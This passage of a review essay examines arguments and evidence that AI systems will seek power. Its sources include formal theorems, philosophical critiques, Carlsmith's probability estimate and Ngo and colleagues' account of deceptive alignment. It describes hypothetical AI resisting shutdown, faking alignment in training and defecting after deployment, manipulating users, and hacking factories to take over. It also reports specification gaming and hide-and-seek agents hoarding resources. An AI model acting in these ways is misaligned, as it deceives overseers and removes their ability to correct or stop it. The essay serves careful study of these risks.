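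The result depends on the ban on negative rewards. Suppose shutdown has a reward of −1 and a recurrent state has a reward of −2, again with five discounted visits. Shutting down is better, at −1 against −10, and it is still better after the rewards are swapped, at −2 against −5. Each visit to the recurrent state adds another negative reward, which gives the agent a reason to stop in both cases. The result also depends on the agent collecting the shutdown reward only once. Turner and colleagues had modelled shutdown as a state whose reward keeps coming, which would make it harder for a recurrent state to be worth more than shutdown.

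The theorems depend most on the assumption of a uniform draw, and the CoinRun result is evidence against it. Under a uniform draw, training would have no bearing on which places the agent tried to reach in a new level, and it would be as likely to head for an arbitrary ledge as for the end. The real agent headed for the end because it applied a pattern it had learned in training. Learned goals seem to depend on features that old and new situations share, so rewards cannot be swapped freely among new states.

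Training could make shutdown either more or less likely. An agent that has learned to reach the end of the level gets nothing from shutting down halfway, so we can predict that it will avoid shutdown without counting goals. An agent that has learned to stop whenever a person asks might well stop in a new situation too. The 90 percent figure is a share of a set of goals, not the probability that a particular agent will resist shutdown.

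The requirement that new states be separate from training is formally easy to meet. If a state is everything on the screen, moving the coin makes every state in the level new. But the agent still sees the same walls and enemies, and it will probably treat them as it did before. If states are defined more coarsely, so that only unfamiliar situations count as new, a random draw becomes more plausible, but the agent is more likely to be able to return to familiar states. The separation and random-draw assumptions are therefore hard to satisfy together. A chatbot whose state is the whole transcript is an extreme case. Every conversation is new, but a transcript only gets longer, so there is no recurring state to swap with shutdown.

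The argument may also fail if the agent could have reached the new states during training but never did. A swap might then make those states so attractive that the agent's behaviour in training would no longer be optimal, which would put the swapped goal outside the compatible set. The argument is safest when the agent could not have reached the new situation during training, as with a level the designers had not yet built.

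### Whether a majority of goals predicts anything

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to counting permutations at all, because an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would do if they were rearranged. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that does not mean he helps her only by luck. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most permutations of his values would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

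The count matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with the permuted values. Krakovna and Kramar come closest to answering this objection, because they permute only what training has left open. Their answer is reasonable for situations unlike anything in training, though it still depends on the random draw. Thorstad thinks that broad training leaves much less open. A simple agent trained to open chests with keys may learn to collect keys for their own sake, but he considers this much less likely in a system trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge. Part of his evidence is that the language model GPT-4o, when he asked whether it would hoard keys and ignore the chests, answered that it would not. That answer shows that the model understands the task, but it is weaker evidence about what the model would do.

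Thorstad also describes a variation on the shutdown problem in which a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, replaces the single "off" state. The agent can move around Dreamland forever but can never leave. If the network is big enough to contain a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, the theorem of Turner and colleagues implies that most reward functions do not disfavour entering it. If that prediction is sound, designers have an easy way to make agents safe. But if a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike, the prediction fails, and the number of states was a poor guide to behaviour in the original problem too.

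The second answer seems right. An agent that wants to make coffee gains nothing from having a thousand ways to count sheep. But this point can also support the original worry, because the coffee is outside Dreamland, which gives the agent a reason to stay out that does not depend on counting states. The example is therefore a stronger objection to the method of proof than to the idea that a machine with a task will avoid being switched off.

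In his earlier paper, Thorstad objects that the theorems ignore the people who design these systems. He argues that showing a good reward function has many bad permutations does not show that designers are likely to choose one of them. He also says that Turner and Tadepalli's prediction that advanced training will produce power-seeking agents goes well beyond what they proved and needs its own argument. He accepts that choosing a good reward function might be hard.

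### Useful to have and worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes the claim that power would be useful to an agent that had it from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Bostrom had conflated the two. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he is not trying to become one, because the money is not worth the time it would take and he might fail. Predicting what an agent will do requires knowing what it would have to give up and risk as well as what it would gain, and how much a sacrifice matters to an agent depends on what it wants.

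Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. He assumes that no possible world is more likely than another to please her, and that how much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes the rest. He also lets her care about how she reaches an outcome, which reward functions over states usually leave out. If Sia most wants to calculate the digits of pi, she may not want to stop to seize resources.

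If Sia faces a single choice between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more options, or a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases:

- Sia leans towards options that leave less to chance. A risky option mixes good and bad results, so its expected value tends to be middling, while a more certain option is more often the best available and also more often the worst.
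- In many decisions, she leans towards keeping her present desires, because a future self with different desires might make choices she now dislikes.
- She leans towards choices that allow more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait for one of four others, and all five values come from the same distribution, she waits in four cases out of five.

The preference for later choices is close to what Turner and colleagues found, but Gallow shows that it is not the same as a preference for survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, she is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices. The example is artificial, since staying alive usually leaves an agent with plenty of choices to make.

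The biases can also conflict. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow replied to readers of a draft that more of Sia's possible plans involve seeking power, which favours such plans, but that the results of those plans are less predictable, which counts against them. He had no idea which effect would be stronger in a given decision.

Other philosophers have questioned the parts of the thesis that Gallow accepts. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that believes a future act would be wrong may have a reason not to adopt goals that would lead it to do it, but that reason would be a moral one, and the instrumental convergence thesis does not assume morality. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's version also needs an account of what it means to "promote"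 a goal.

### A defence with limits

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) reads Gallow and Thorstad as showing that the thesis lacks support, not that it is false, and tries to provide that support. He replaces rewards and MDPs with decision trees, in which an agent passes through choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. The agent maximizes expected utility, and the utilities of the outcomes are random. No outcome is more likely than another to get a high value, no pattern of values is ruled out in advance, and the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

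In this setting, power is the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the position with more. If the extra range extends in every direction, as it might when an agent gains money or computing power useful for any purpose, the agent is practically certain to choose that position and will even take a small risk to reach it. Tarsney also proves a weaker result for cases in which one position offers a permuted copy of what the other offers, plus extra range in every direction.

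Survival fits this definition fairly well. A dead agent can only remain inactive, and a living agent can usually choose to remain inactive too. Tarsney admits that this is an idealization, as are options that add possibilities without removing any. Most real choices involve giving something up.

That limits how much the thesis can predict, and Tarsney proves this limit is unavoidable. No ranking of all possible positions by power can match what random agents will tend to choose, unless we know more about where their goals come from. His proof compares two kinds of control. With four possible outcomes, for example, one position lets the agent rule out a single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

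An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes and hates the fourth prefers to rule out the fourth, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that wants only one of the four prefers to raise the chance of that outcome, which gives it 1/2 rather than 1/3. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on whether agents tend to be easy or hard to please. The modeller has to choose a distribution of goals before POWER can be calculated for any state.

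The difficulty is smaller when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. For an agent that maximizes expected utility, no outcome could be better than having this power, whatever its goals, and having close to it would be nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most predictive for systems that could realistically achieve absolute power or something close to it. Instrumental convergence may predict rather little in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other good things. This is similar to Bostrom's view that the case is clearest for a superintelligence without serious rivals.

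Even absolute power in this sense need not reduce anyone else's power. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking, so they all have absolute power over the pizza at once. He thinks power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and will not give way, but he leaves the conditions for future work.

He also leaves open how close the goals of real AI systems are to random ones. He writes that such systems might have values that predictably make them disinclined to seek power, or values good enough that any power they gained would do no harm.

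## Power-seeking as a step in an argument for existential risk

The theorems cover how many goals favor power-seeking, but not which goals real systems will have. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asked how likely it is that AI systems will permanently take power away from humanity by 2070. Power-seeking is one step in his argument, and the others concern what engineers will be able to build, what companies will choose to deploy, and whether people will correct failures in time. Carlsmith, who worked on existential risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assigned a probability to each step. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures human civilization could realistically have.

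### The systems and the behaviour

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems with three properties, which he abbreviates as APS:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
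- Strategic awareness: its model represents with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

Unlike a thermostat, the Go-playing program AlphaGo makes plans, but it models only the board, so it has no strategic awareness. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if people tried to turn it off, and would use that prediction in its plans. Language models are harder to classify. GPT-3, from 2020, could write a business plan on request, but that counts as agentic planning only if it chose its words to further some objective.

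These conditions are looser than those in the theorems. An APS system need not maximize expected utility, have simple or long-term objectives, or plan all the time. It only has to behave enough like a planner that people can predict its behavior by treating it as one. Carlsmith says this vagueness is one of the most likely ways his argument could mislead.

He describes power informally as something that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, and refers readers to Turner and colleagues for a formal definition. Misaligned power-seeking is an active effort to gain or keep power that the designers did not intend and that arises from problems with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent, not misaligned. If an AI that runs an electrical grid supplies only one of two towns in certain storms because its objectives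 are flawed, its behavior is misaligned and may do great harm, but it is not power-seeking. It would become power-seeking if the system hacked into extra computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted people's attempts to remove it from the grid.

Carlsmith focuses on power-seeking because it makes a failure harder to contain. Nuclear contamination is difficult to clean up, but unlike a power-seeking system, it does not try to spread or plan around the clean-up crew. An AI system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't fight to keep that power.

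Carlsmith's definition of misaligned power-seeking is harder to apply than the theorems' definition of POWER, which anyone with a model of the environment and a distribution of goals can calculate. To identify misaligned power-seeking, an observer has to know what the designers intended and what the system was trying to do, and Carlsmith says he has no rigorous way to separate faulty objectives from other faults.

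### Six premises and a product

Each probability in Carlsmith's argument assumes that the earlier premises are true. The last column multiplies them as it goes.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in misaligned ways if deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
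| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways that cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage in total. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 percent. The first figure is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which draws on research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. He invites readers to substitute their own. Someone who is certain that APS systems will be possible by 2070 and accepts the other figures gets about 8 percent.

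Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly in the second premise. If people want tables, and the cheapest tables are flammable, then there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would prefer fireproof ones. Companies might likewise build strategic planners because planning is useful, because the cheapest training methods produce it, or because it arises unintentionally in sophisticated systems. His main reservation is that collections of specialized programs might do the same tasks. One program could generate business plans, another could predict their earnings, and a third could check whether they were legal. But such a collection might itself be an APS system, even if none of its parts were.

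Carlsmith found the third premise, a comparison, the hardest to think about. He expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would not seek power in a misaligned way in any physically possible situation. But the premise concerns only the situations a deployed system will actually meet, and developers can limit those situations, monitor the system and restrict what it can do. A dangerous system must also look good enough to deploy. It might do so by pretending to be safe, but it would have to care about being deployed, stand to gain from it and escape detection. Carlsmith thinks companies might also deploy dangerous systems without being deceived, because the systems are profitable, a competitor might get there first, or managers overrate their ability to control them.

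The fourth premise involves damage roughly equal to that of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first, so for the premise to hold, people must have responded to them inadequately. Even if it does hold, he thinks the damage would more likely than not stop short of what the fifth premise describes. After a serious failure, companies might recall products and governments might pass laws or agree on bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to use less nuclear power. These corrections could fail if AI improves too quickly for people to learn from failures, or if safer systems are so costly that careful developers fall behind careless ones.

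The sixth premise concerns only disempowerment that humans did not choose. Carlsmith allows that sharing power with AI systems might eventually be right. He gives little weight to the hope that any sufficiently intelligent system would discover good values on its own, since a program built to lose at chess does not start playing to win as it gets smarter.

In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. The note does not include new figures for the separate premises, but none of them would have to change much. Raising the first five to 74, 91, 46, 74 and 46 percent is enough to bring the product to 10 percent.

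That sensitivity is a reason to put little weight on the overall probability, as Carlsmith acknowledges. His low and high estimates for the premises multiply to about 1 percent and about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. These figures reflect one person's confidence in a scenario and do not measure how much any system seeks power.

### Objections to multiplying

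One objection to arguments of this form is that they make any conclusion look unlikely. Many people hesitate to give a premise a probability above, say, 90 percent, and six premises at 90 percent multiply to only 53 percent. People may also fail to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, that would be strong evidence of how well humanity was coping, and people should take it into account when estimating the probability of the next premise.

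Carlsmith replies that an argument with fewer premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also restates his argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again multiply to about 5 percent. The match is weak support for his estimate, because he had grown used to the longer version and tried to keep the two consistent.

The product also leaves out catastrophes that do not fit the premises. Researchers might build an APS system out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system that falls short of the APS conditions might seek power anyway. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

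Two of his doubts suggest instead that the risk may be lower. The argument relies on a detailed vision of the future, and such visions usually turn out wrong. The people he discusses it with most are also his friends and colleagues, many of whom became so because they already worried about AI. He tried to allow for both, but there is no obvious way to check whether he allowed enough.

### From bad objectives to power

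The third and fourth premises depend on the instrumental convergence thesis, though none of the six states it. In Carlsmith's version, if an APS system pursues problematic objectives in some situations, we should expect it by default to seek power in unintended ways in some situations too. He presents this as an empirical claim that could be false.

Carlsmith's evidence from existing systems is a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI set up between two teams of simulated agents. The hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, and neither team was rewarded for touching objects. The hiders learned to wall themselves in with movable blocks, and the seekers learned to use a ramp to get over the wall. The hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it away, although they had no direct use for it. The game shows that learning can lead agents to take control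 of resources because these help with something else. Carlsmith acknowledges that it doesn't show the agents planned this. Also, nobody was trying to train the behaviour away.

Critics have pointed out that people plan strategically too, yet most do not devote their lives to gaining power. Carlsmith answers that most people will not found a billion-dollar company, because the likely return is not worth the effort, but nearly everyone would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. This is a good answer, but it narrows the thesis, because it predicts power-seeking mainly where power is easy to get. Gallow later made a similar point, that usefulness alone does not make power worth pursuing.

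Another objection is that humans want power because of how they evolved, and that developers could simply train AI systems not to want it. Carlsmith takes this more seriously than the charge of anthropomorphism, since developers will presumably penalize any power-seeking they see. The grid system might still favour one town but never consider a plan to gain power. Its model of the world would be good enough to show that power would help, but its planning would have to ignore this every time. He calls this "a delicate dance" but admits it might be easy to train, in which case much of the danger would disappear.

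### The argument in terms of training

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, criticized most earlier arguments of this kind for using abstract concepts and not engaging with how engineers now train AI. Their paper, presented at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, grew out of a report of the same title that Ngo had written alone (Ngo, 2022). Both start from a scenario in which developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level on a wide range of cognitive tasks. The developers train a large neural network to predict data and then apply reinforcement learning, with rewards based largely on human feedback.

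In their conference paper, Ngo and colleagues define a network as having a goal if it represents possible outcomes internally, represents which plans would lead to them, and consistently uses both to choose actions that it predicts will bring about the outcomes it favours. This definition is more specific than Carlsmith's notion of an objective because researchers could, in principle, look inside a network for such representations. In a program that plays Capture the Flag, for example, they have found individual neurons that respond when an opponent takes the program's flag. But representing an event is only part of having a goal, and Ngo and colleagues call it an open question how far existing networks plan in this way.

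They take their formal definition of power-seeking, a tendency to move to states with more POWER, from Turner and colleagues. Elsewhere they use the term for behaviours such as acquiring resources, making copies and avoiding shutdown, and their argument makes no further use of the formal definition. They summarise the theorems without mentioning that optimal policies choose less POWER in some cases, or that Krakovna and Kramar's result depends on goals being drawn at random.

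"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" first argues that many goals give an AI reason to seek power. It focuses on "broadly-scoped" goals, which apply over long periods and in unfamiliar situations. Russell's coffee robot has a narrower goal, so survival is useful to it only until it has fetched the coffee. Broadly-scoped goals therefore answer LeCun's objection that survival has no value once an errand is finished, but only if training produces such goals. The paper's example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English and that then followed them in French as well. This shows a behavior spreading to a new language, which is much less than a goal spreading over years or continents.

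The second claim is that training would reinforce the goals that motivate power-seeking. Suppose training rewards one action, but another would better serve the network's own goal. If that goal concerns only immediate results, the network takes the unrewarded action, and training changes it until it stops. A network that plans further ahead may take the rewarded action throughout training to avoid being changed, then switch after deployment, which is called deceptive alignment. High reward would also make people more likely to trust the network and deploy more copies of it. Deceptive alignment makes power-seeking especially hard to measure, because both networks behave equally well by the end of training.

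A network would have to recognize when training was over, so Ngo and colleagues tested a related ability in GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They showed it the opening paragraphs of CNN articles and asked whether each could have been in its training data. According to an expanded version of Ngo's report, GPT-4 correctly classified all ten articles, which were from 2020 and 2023. With all information about dates removed, it made one mistake and gave three ambiguous answers. The test shows that a model can tell old news from new, but the sample was small and the test did not measure whether a model would behave differently as a result.

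Ngo and colleagues also discuss another way power-seeking could emerge. Many tasks require resources, so training may reward an agent for acquiring them so often that it comes to want resources for their own sake. Carlsmith sets this possibility aside, and it falls outside the original argument, in which power is only a means to other goals.

The third claim is that misaligned AGIs could gain control of key levers of power. Ngo and colleagues expect this to come at humanity's expense because some kinds of power, such as military power, are zero-sum, and because people would use whatever power they had to switch off or correct misaligned systems. The expanded version of the report sketches two ways this could happen. In one, people hand more and more decisions to AI assistants, which manipulate them or give them biased information, until the assistants effectively run large companies. In the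 other, AGIs design new weapons, gain access to factories by hacking or persuasion, and use the weapons to extort or attack people. Ngo and colleagues offer both scenarios as illustrations and give no probabilities for them.

### What changed between the versions

Ngo's 2022 report described three phases of training, in which a network learns to plan, then comes to understand its own situation, and finally generalizes its goals beyond what humans can supervise. The 2024 conference paper replaced this sequence with three contributing factors: exploiting flaws in the reward, learning misaligned goals, and seeking power. The 2022 report opened by saying that AGIs "will likely" pursue very undesirable goals unless people take substantial action, whereas the 2024 abstract says only that they "could" learn to do so. The body of the later paper, however, still says that such systems would likely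 seek power.

The report also argued at length that good goals would not generalize as well as bad ones. An AGI trained to obey people, for example, might learn to manipulate them into giving orders that increased its power. The conference paper drops this argument from its main text and moves the routes to power into an appendix. It adds the tests of GPT-4 and cites newer work, including Krakovna and Kramar's theorem and early experiments on language models.

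Ngo and colleagues link only one addition directly to the paper's status as a reviewed manuscript: a note that it mainly analyses existing findings and does not offer new experiments or theory. They do not explain the other changes, though in the expanded version they thank several readers for extensive feedback. The changes made the argument easier for machine-learning researchers to examine, but its central prediction remained untested.

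### How much evidence there was in 2023

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (Hadshar, 2023) examines how well the evidence supports the argument. Hadshar worked with the research group AI Impacts and used Carlsmith's definition of power-seeking. Her review covers whether AI systems will develop misaligned goals and whether they will seek power to achieve them. It does not assess in depth when such systems will arrive or whether they could disempower humanity.

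Hadshar drew on published research, a new database of empirical examples, and interviews with six AI researchers, all of whom worked on existential risk. She says that she lacked the resources for a representative sample and chose people who knew the evidence. The interviews therefore show how people who already took the danger seriously judged the case for it.

She found the strongest empirical evidence for specification gaming, in which a system meets its objective as written but not as intended. One source she cites lists more than 70 examples. In a boat-racing game, OpenAI's agent earned more points by circling to hit the same targets than by finishing the race, even though it repeatedly crashed and caught fire. A healthcare system deployed in 2019 used the cost of care to estimate how ill patients were. Because Black patients had less access to care and so cost less, it rated them as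 less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. These cases show that objectives go wrong in practice, but neither system sought power.

The evidence that systems learn the wrong goal from a correct objective was weaker. Hadshar found examples only in demonstrations, not in deployed systems, and researchers could not tell from behaviour alone whether a system had learned a goal at all. A wrong goal may also make a system perform poorly. One program learned to treat a ruler in a photograph as a sign that a tumour was malignant, so it would do badly on more varied photographs. Hadshar argues that people are unlikely to deploy systems with such obvious faults. This matters for Carlsmith's third premise, which requires systems that have dangerous objectives but still perform well enough to be attractive to deploy.

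For power-seeking itself, she judged the conceptual arguments strong, the formal case relatively strong and the empirical evidence weak. Agents had sought power in toy environments, but as of October 2023 she knew of no public example of misaligned power-seeking by an AI system in the real world. Language models had expressed a wish for power, but they might have been imitating text from their training. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right, could also count as power-seeking because it may increase a model's influence over the user, but she thought imitation was a more likely explanation here too.

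She thought examples might be lacking because the models of the time were not capable or goal-directed enough. If so, the lack of examples in 2023 was weak evidence against the argument, but the argument also had little observed behaviour to support it. Several interviewees told her that their concern was based only in small part on empirical evidence. One of them, Victoria Krakovna, estimated that hers was based about 60 percent on theory and 40 percent on examples, but said she was partly guessing.

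Hadshar concluded that the evidence was "concerning but inconclusive", and that nobody could be very confident either that the risk was large or that it did not exist. This seems fair for the empirical evidence, but she was too generous to the theory. She wrote that Krakovna and Kramar show that agents which learn a goal are likely to seek power, but she did not mention the assumptions behind the result. Her sources also overlap. Krakovna co-authored that result, compiled a list of specification-gaming examples that fed into the database, and was one of the six people interviewed.

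Philosophers have since challenged the part of the case that Hadshar thought strongest. Thorstad argued in 2026 that broad training leaves few goals open. This bears on Carlsmith's third premise, because ordinary training might then rule out many dangerous objectives before anyone deploys the system. Tarsney concluded in 2025 that instrumental convergence is most predictive for systems within reach of near-absolute power. Carlsmith had set a much lower bar for his APS systems, which need only outperform people at some important tasks, and he had deliberately avoided assuming that one system would dominate the world. If Tarsney is right, the step from bad objectives to power-seeking is least secure for the weaker and more numerous systems that Carlsmith chose to include.

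## Power-seeking as a problem on research agendas

In 2021 and 2022 Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and several co-authors drew up lists of safety problems for machine-learning researchers to work on. The first list mentioned power-seeking in only one sentence. Nine months later they listed it among eight hazards they thought could contribute to an existential catastrophe, and preventing it had become a research problem called power aversion. The aim was to give models incentives to avoid power, or at least not to take more than a task requires.

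### One sentence in 2021

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divided safety research into four areas. Robustness means making systems withstand unusual events and deliberate attacks. Monitoring helps people notice hazards, such as abilities a model's designers did not know it had. Alignment means giving systems good objectives and getting them to pursue those objectives safely. Systemic safety covers a system's surroundings, such as the security of the computers it runs on.

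Power-seeking appears at the end of the alignment part, in a passage on unintended consequences. The main examples are engineers who polluted the world while trying to modernize it and platforms that got many of their users addicted by maximizing clicks, neither of which is about power. The paper suggests building agents that prefer reversible actions and leave alone anything whose value is unclear. It adds that unintended instrumental goals such as self-preservation or power-seeking sometimes emerge, and that researchers could try to detect and mitigate them.

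The paper does not define power-seeking or propose a test for it. It refers readers looking for detection methods to an earlier passage on unexpected abilities, such as the arithmetic that GPT-3 picked up without specific training. It suggests that large research groups scan new models with a growing set of tests, and that researchers check those tests by implanting a hidden behaviour and seeing whether the tests find it. An implanted case of power-seeking would give researchers a known answer to check a test against, somewhat as schoolteachers' judgments did for the Binet scale. However, it would validate the test only for the kind of power-seeking that researchers already know how to implant.

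The 2021 agenda also leaves out existential risk, which was the main reason people worried about power-seeking. Hendrycks helped explain the omission in 2022, in the fifth post of the Pragmatic AI Safety series on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers already took existential risk seriously. The agenda was written for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of the subject. The post revisits many of the same problems with existential risk as the reason to work on them, and it describes power-averseness as extremely neglected.

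### Hazards and the risk equation

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) wrote about existential risk ("x-risk") for machine-learning researchers. They described it as unlikely but worth preparing for, and said that some estimates of its probability were below 10 percent. One of the two sources they cited for this, Carlsmith, had raised his estimate to more than 10 percent the month before.

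Their vocabulary comes from safety engineering. A hazard is a source of danger with the potential to harm. Exposure is the extent to which people or property are subject to the hazard, and vulnerability is how susceptible they are to damage from it. These combine in what they call a notional equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The owners of a chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, the exposure by building far from towns, and the vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. The multiplication signs in the formula mean only that the factors interact, so nobody can use it to calculate a risk. In a longer version of the formula, Hendrycks and Mazeika divide by people's ability to cope with an accident. If people lost control of a human-level AI, that ability might be zero, and the risk would have no upper limit.

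The equation is mainly useful for sorting research. Robustness work reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure, and alignment reduces the hazard. Hendrycks and Mazeika put power aversion under alignment because they count a tendency to seek power as a hazard inside the system. But power-seeking affects more than one part of the equation. According to the forum post, models with less power would cause less damage and would also be easier to shut down and correct, which would improve people's ability to cope.

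"Hazard" may also be too mild a word for the behaviour Carlsmith feared. Hendrycks and Mazeika define a threat as a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability, which describes that behaviour better.

The other seven hazards on their list are weaponized AI, human dependence on machines, the erosion of people's ability to reason together, objectives that miss what people value, the permanent lock-in of one group's values, unexpected new abilities or goals, and deception. They call all eight speculative. The hazards overlap, since a system that seeks power has a reason to deceive the people monitoring it.

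Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest measuring reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90 percent is one nine and 99.99 percent is four. Each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely. Most products are reliable enough at some number of nines, but no number is enough for an existential risk, because a single failure is permanent. Applying this scale to power-seeking would require counting how often a model takes more power than it should, and the agendas contain no rule for counting this.

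### What had "been shown"

In an appendix, Hendrycks and Mazeika write that "it has been shown that agents have incentives to acquire and maintain power", citing the NeurIPS paper on optimal policies by Turner and colleagues. That paper proved a narrower result, which applies to optimal policies for most reward functions in finite Markov decision processes with certain symmetries.

"Most" can also mean as little as half of each orbit, and Turner and Tadepalli needed a further result to raise the share to three-quarters in one of the original paper's small examples. "Acquire" is too strong as well, because Turner and colleagues had downgraded their claim about acquiring resources to a conjecture.

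Specialists continued to state the theorem's conditions. In 2023 Krakovna and Kramar still called the theoretical understanding of power-seeking "relatively limited", and when Thorstad restated the theorem in 2026, he kept its symmetry condition. Hendrycks and Mazeika are more exact later in their paper, where they specify optimal policies in finite MDPs, but they call the assumptions "weak", which is not true of perfect optimality.

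Their main text makes a different argument, which may be better than the citation. They write that people have strong incentives to build agents that can accomplish a broad set of goals, and that such an agent has a reason to acquire power. The theorem compares many possible agents with one goal each, whereas this argument concerns one agent with many goals. Suppose a general-purpose assistant does not know what its users will ask for tomorrow. The best state to wait in is the one from which it could do well on the widest range of requests, which is close to what POWER measures. This argument does not depend on what a majority of reward functions favour, but it does assume that the assistant cares today about tomorrow's requests. An assistant that treats each request as a separate job has no such reason to prepare.

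### Penalties, limits and estimates

According to the forum post Hendrycks co-wrote, he and his collaborators were working on ways to penalize, limit, classify and estimate a model's power. The post and the x-risk paper describe the same more advanced versions. One model could assess the power of other agents and identify those gaining more than they need, and developers could use these assessments to penalize a model in training. Another model could predict what kinds of power a task requires, and how much, before an agent starts it. Most ambitiously, developers might build models that are averse to having power and turn it down even when it would help.

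Engineers already apply a simpler form of power aversion, the principle of least privilege, which Hendrycks and Mazeika include among their principles of safe design. An agent gets only the permissions and power that its task requires. Power aversion is harder to check than a list of permissions because the restraint is inside the model, but it would also cover power that nobody granted, such as influence over a user who has come to trust the model.

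All of these proposals depend on knowing how much power a task needs, which is ambiguous unless the required chance of success is specified. In the coffee example, switching off the human raises the robot's chance of success from about 90 percent to certainty, so this step is necessary only if 90 percent is not good enough. Designers would have to decide how low a chance of success to accept, and the agendas contain no rule for deciding.

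Hendrycks and Mazeika cite *The Bases of Social Power*, a 1959 work by the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven, on the kinds of power, but don't list its categories. French and Raven distinguished five sources of one person's influence over another: the ability to reward, the ability to punish, a recognized right to give orders, being someone others identify with, and expertise. These categories could help a tester distinguish a model that influences people through expertise from one that makes threats.

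But the classification is about influence between people. It does not obviously cover a spare copy on another server or a larger share of computing hardware, which were closer to what Omohundro had in mind. Penalizing only the social kinds of power would not discourage a model from seeking the others. POWER has the opposite weakness, because it combines every kind of option into one number and cannot show whether an agent's advantage comes from hardware or from threats.

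The forum post's claim that there had been "no attempt at power-averseness", apart from some study of power-seeking in general and of resistance to shutdown, seems too strong given the method Turner presented in his May 2022 dissertation. Under attainable utility preservation, an agent earns reward for its task and is penalized whenever it changes its ability to do a range of other tasks. A factory robot would be penalized for breaking an expensive machine, because it could no longer do some jobs, and for taking control of a second machine, because it could then do more. Since POWER is an agent's average ability across many goals, this method comes close to penalizing changes in POWER.

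Turner tested the method in small gridworlds and then in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by fixed rules. The agents behaved more cautiously, and in the complex environments they performed their tasks just as well. Surprisingly, the method worked even when the other tasks were random and carried no information about what the designers wanted. The method was relevant to power-seeking, but its purpose was to limit side effects, and Turner says he has no approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power, so the problem had no proven solution in 2022.

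### Ratings and x-risk sheets

Hendrycks and Mazeika rate twelve research problems with one to three dots on three scales. Importance is how much risk would fall if researchers made substantial progress, neglectedness is how little work the problem has had, and tractability is how much progress extra resources would probably bring. Seven of the twelve are enough to show where power aversion stood:

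| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power aversion | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Machine learning for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Value clarification (AI that does moral philosophy) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 |

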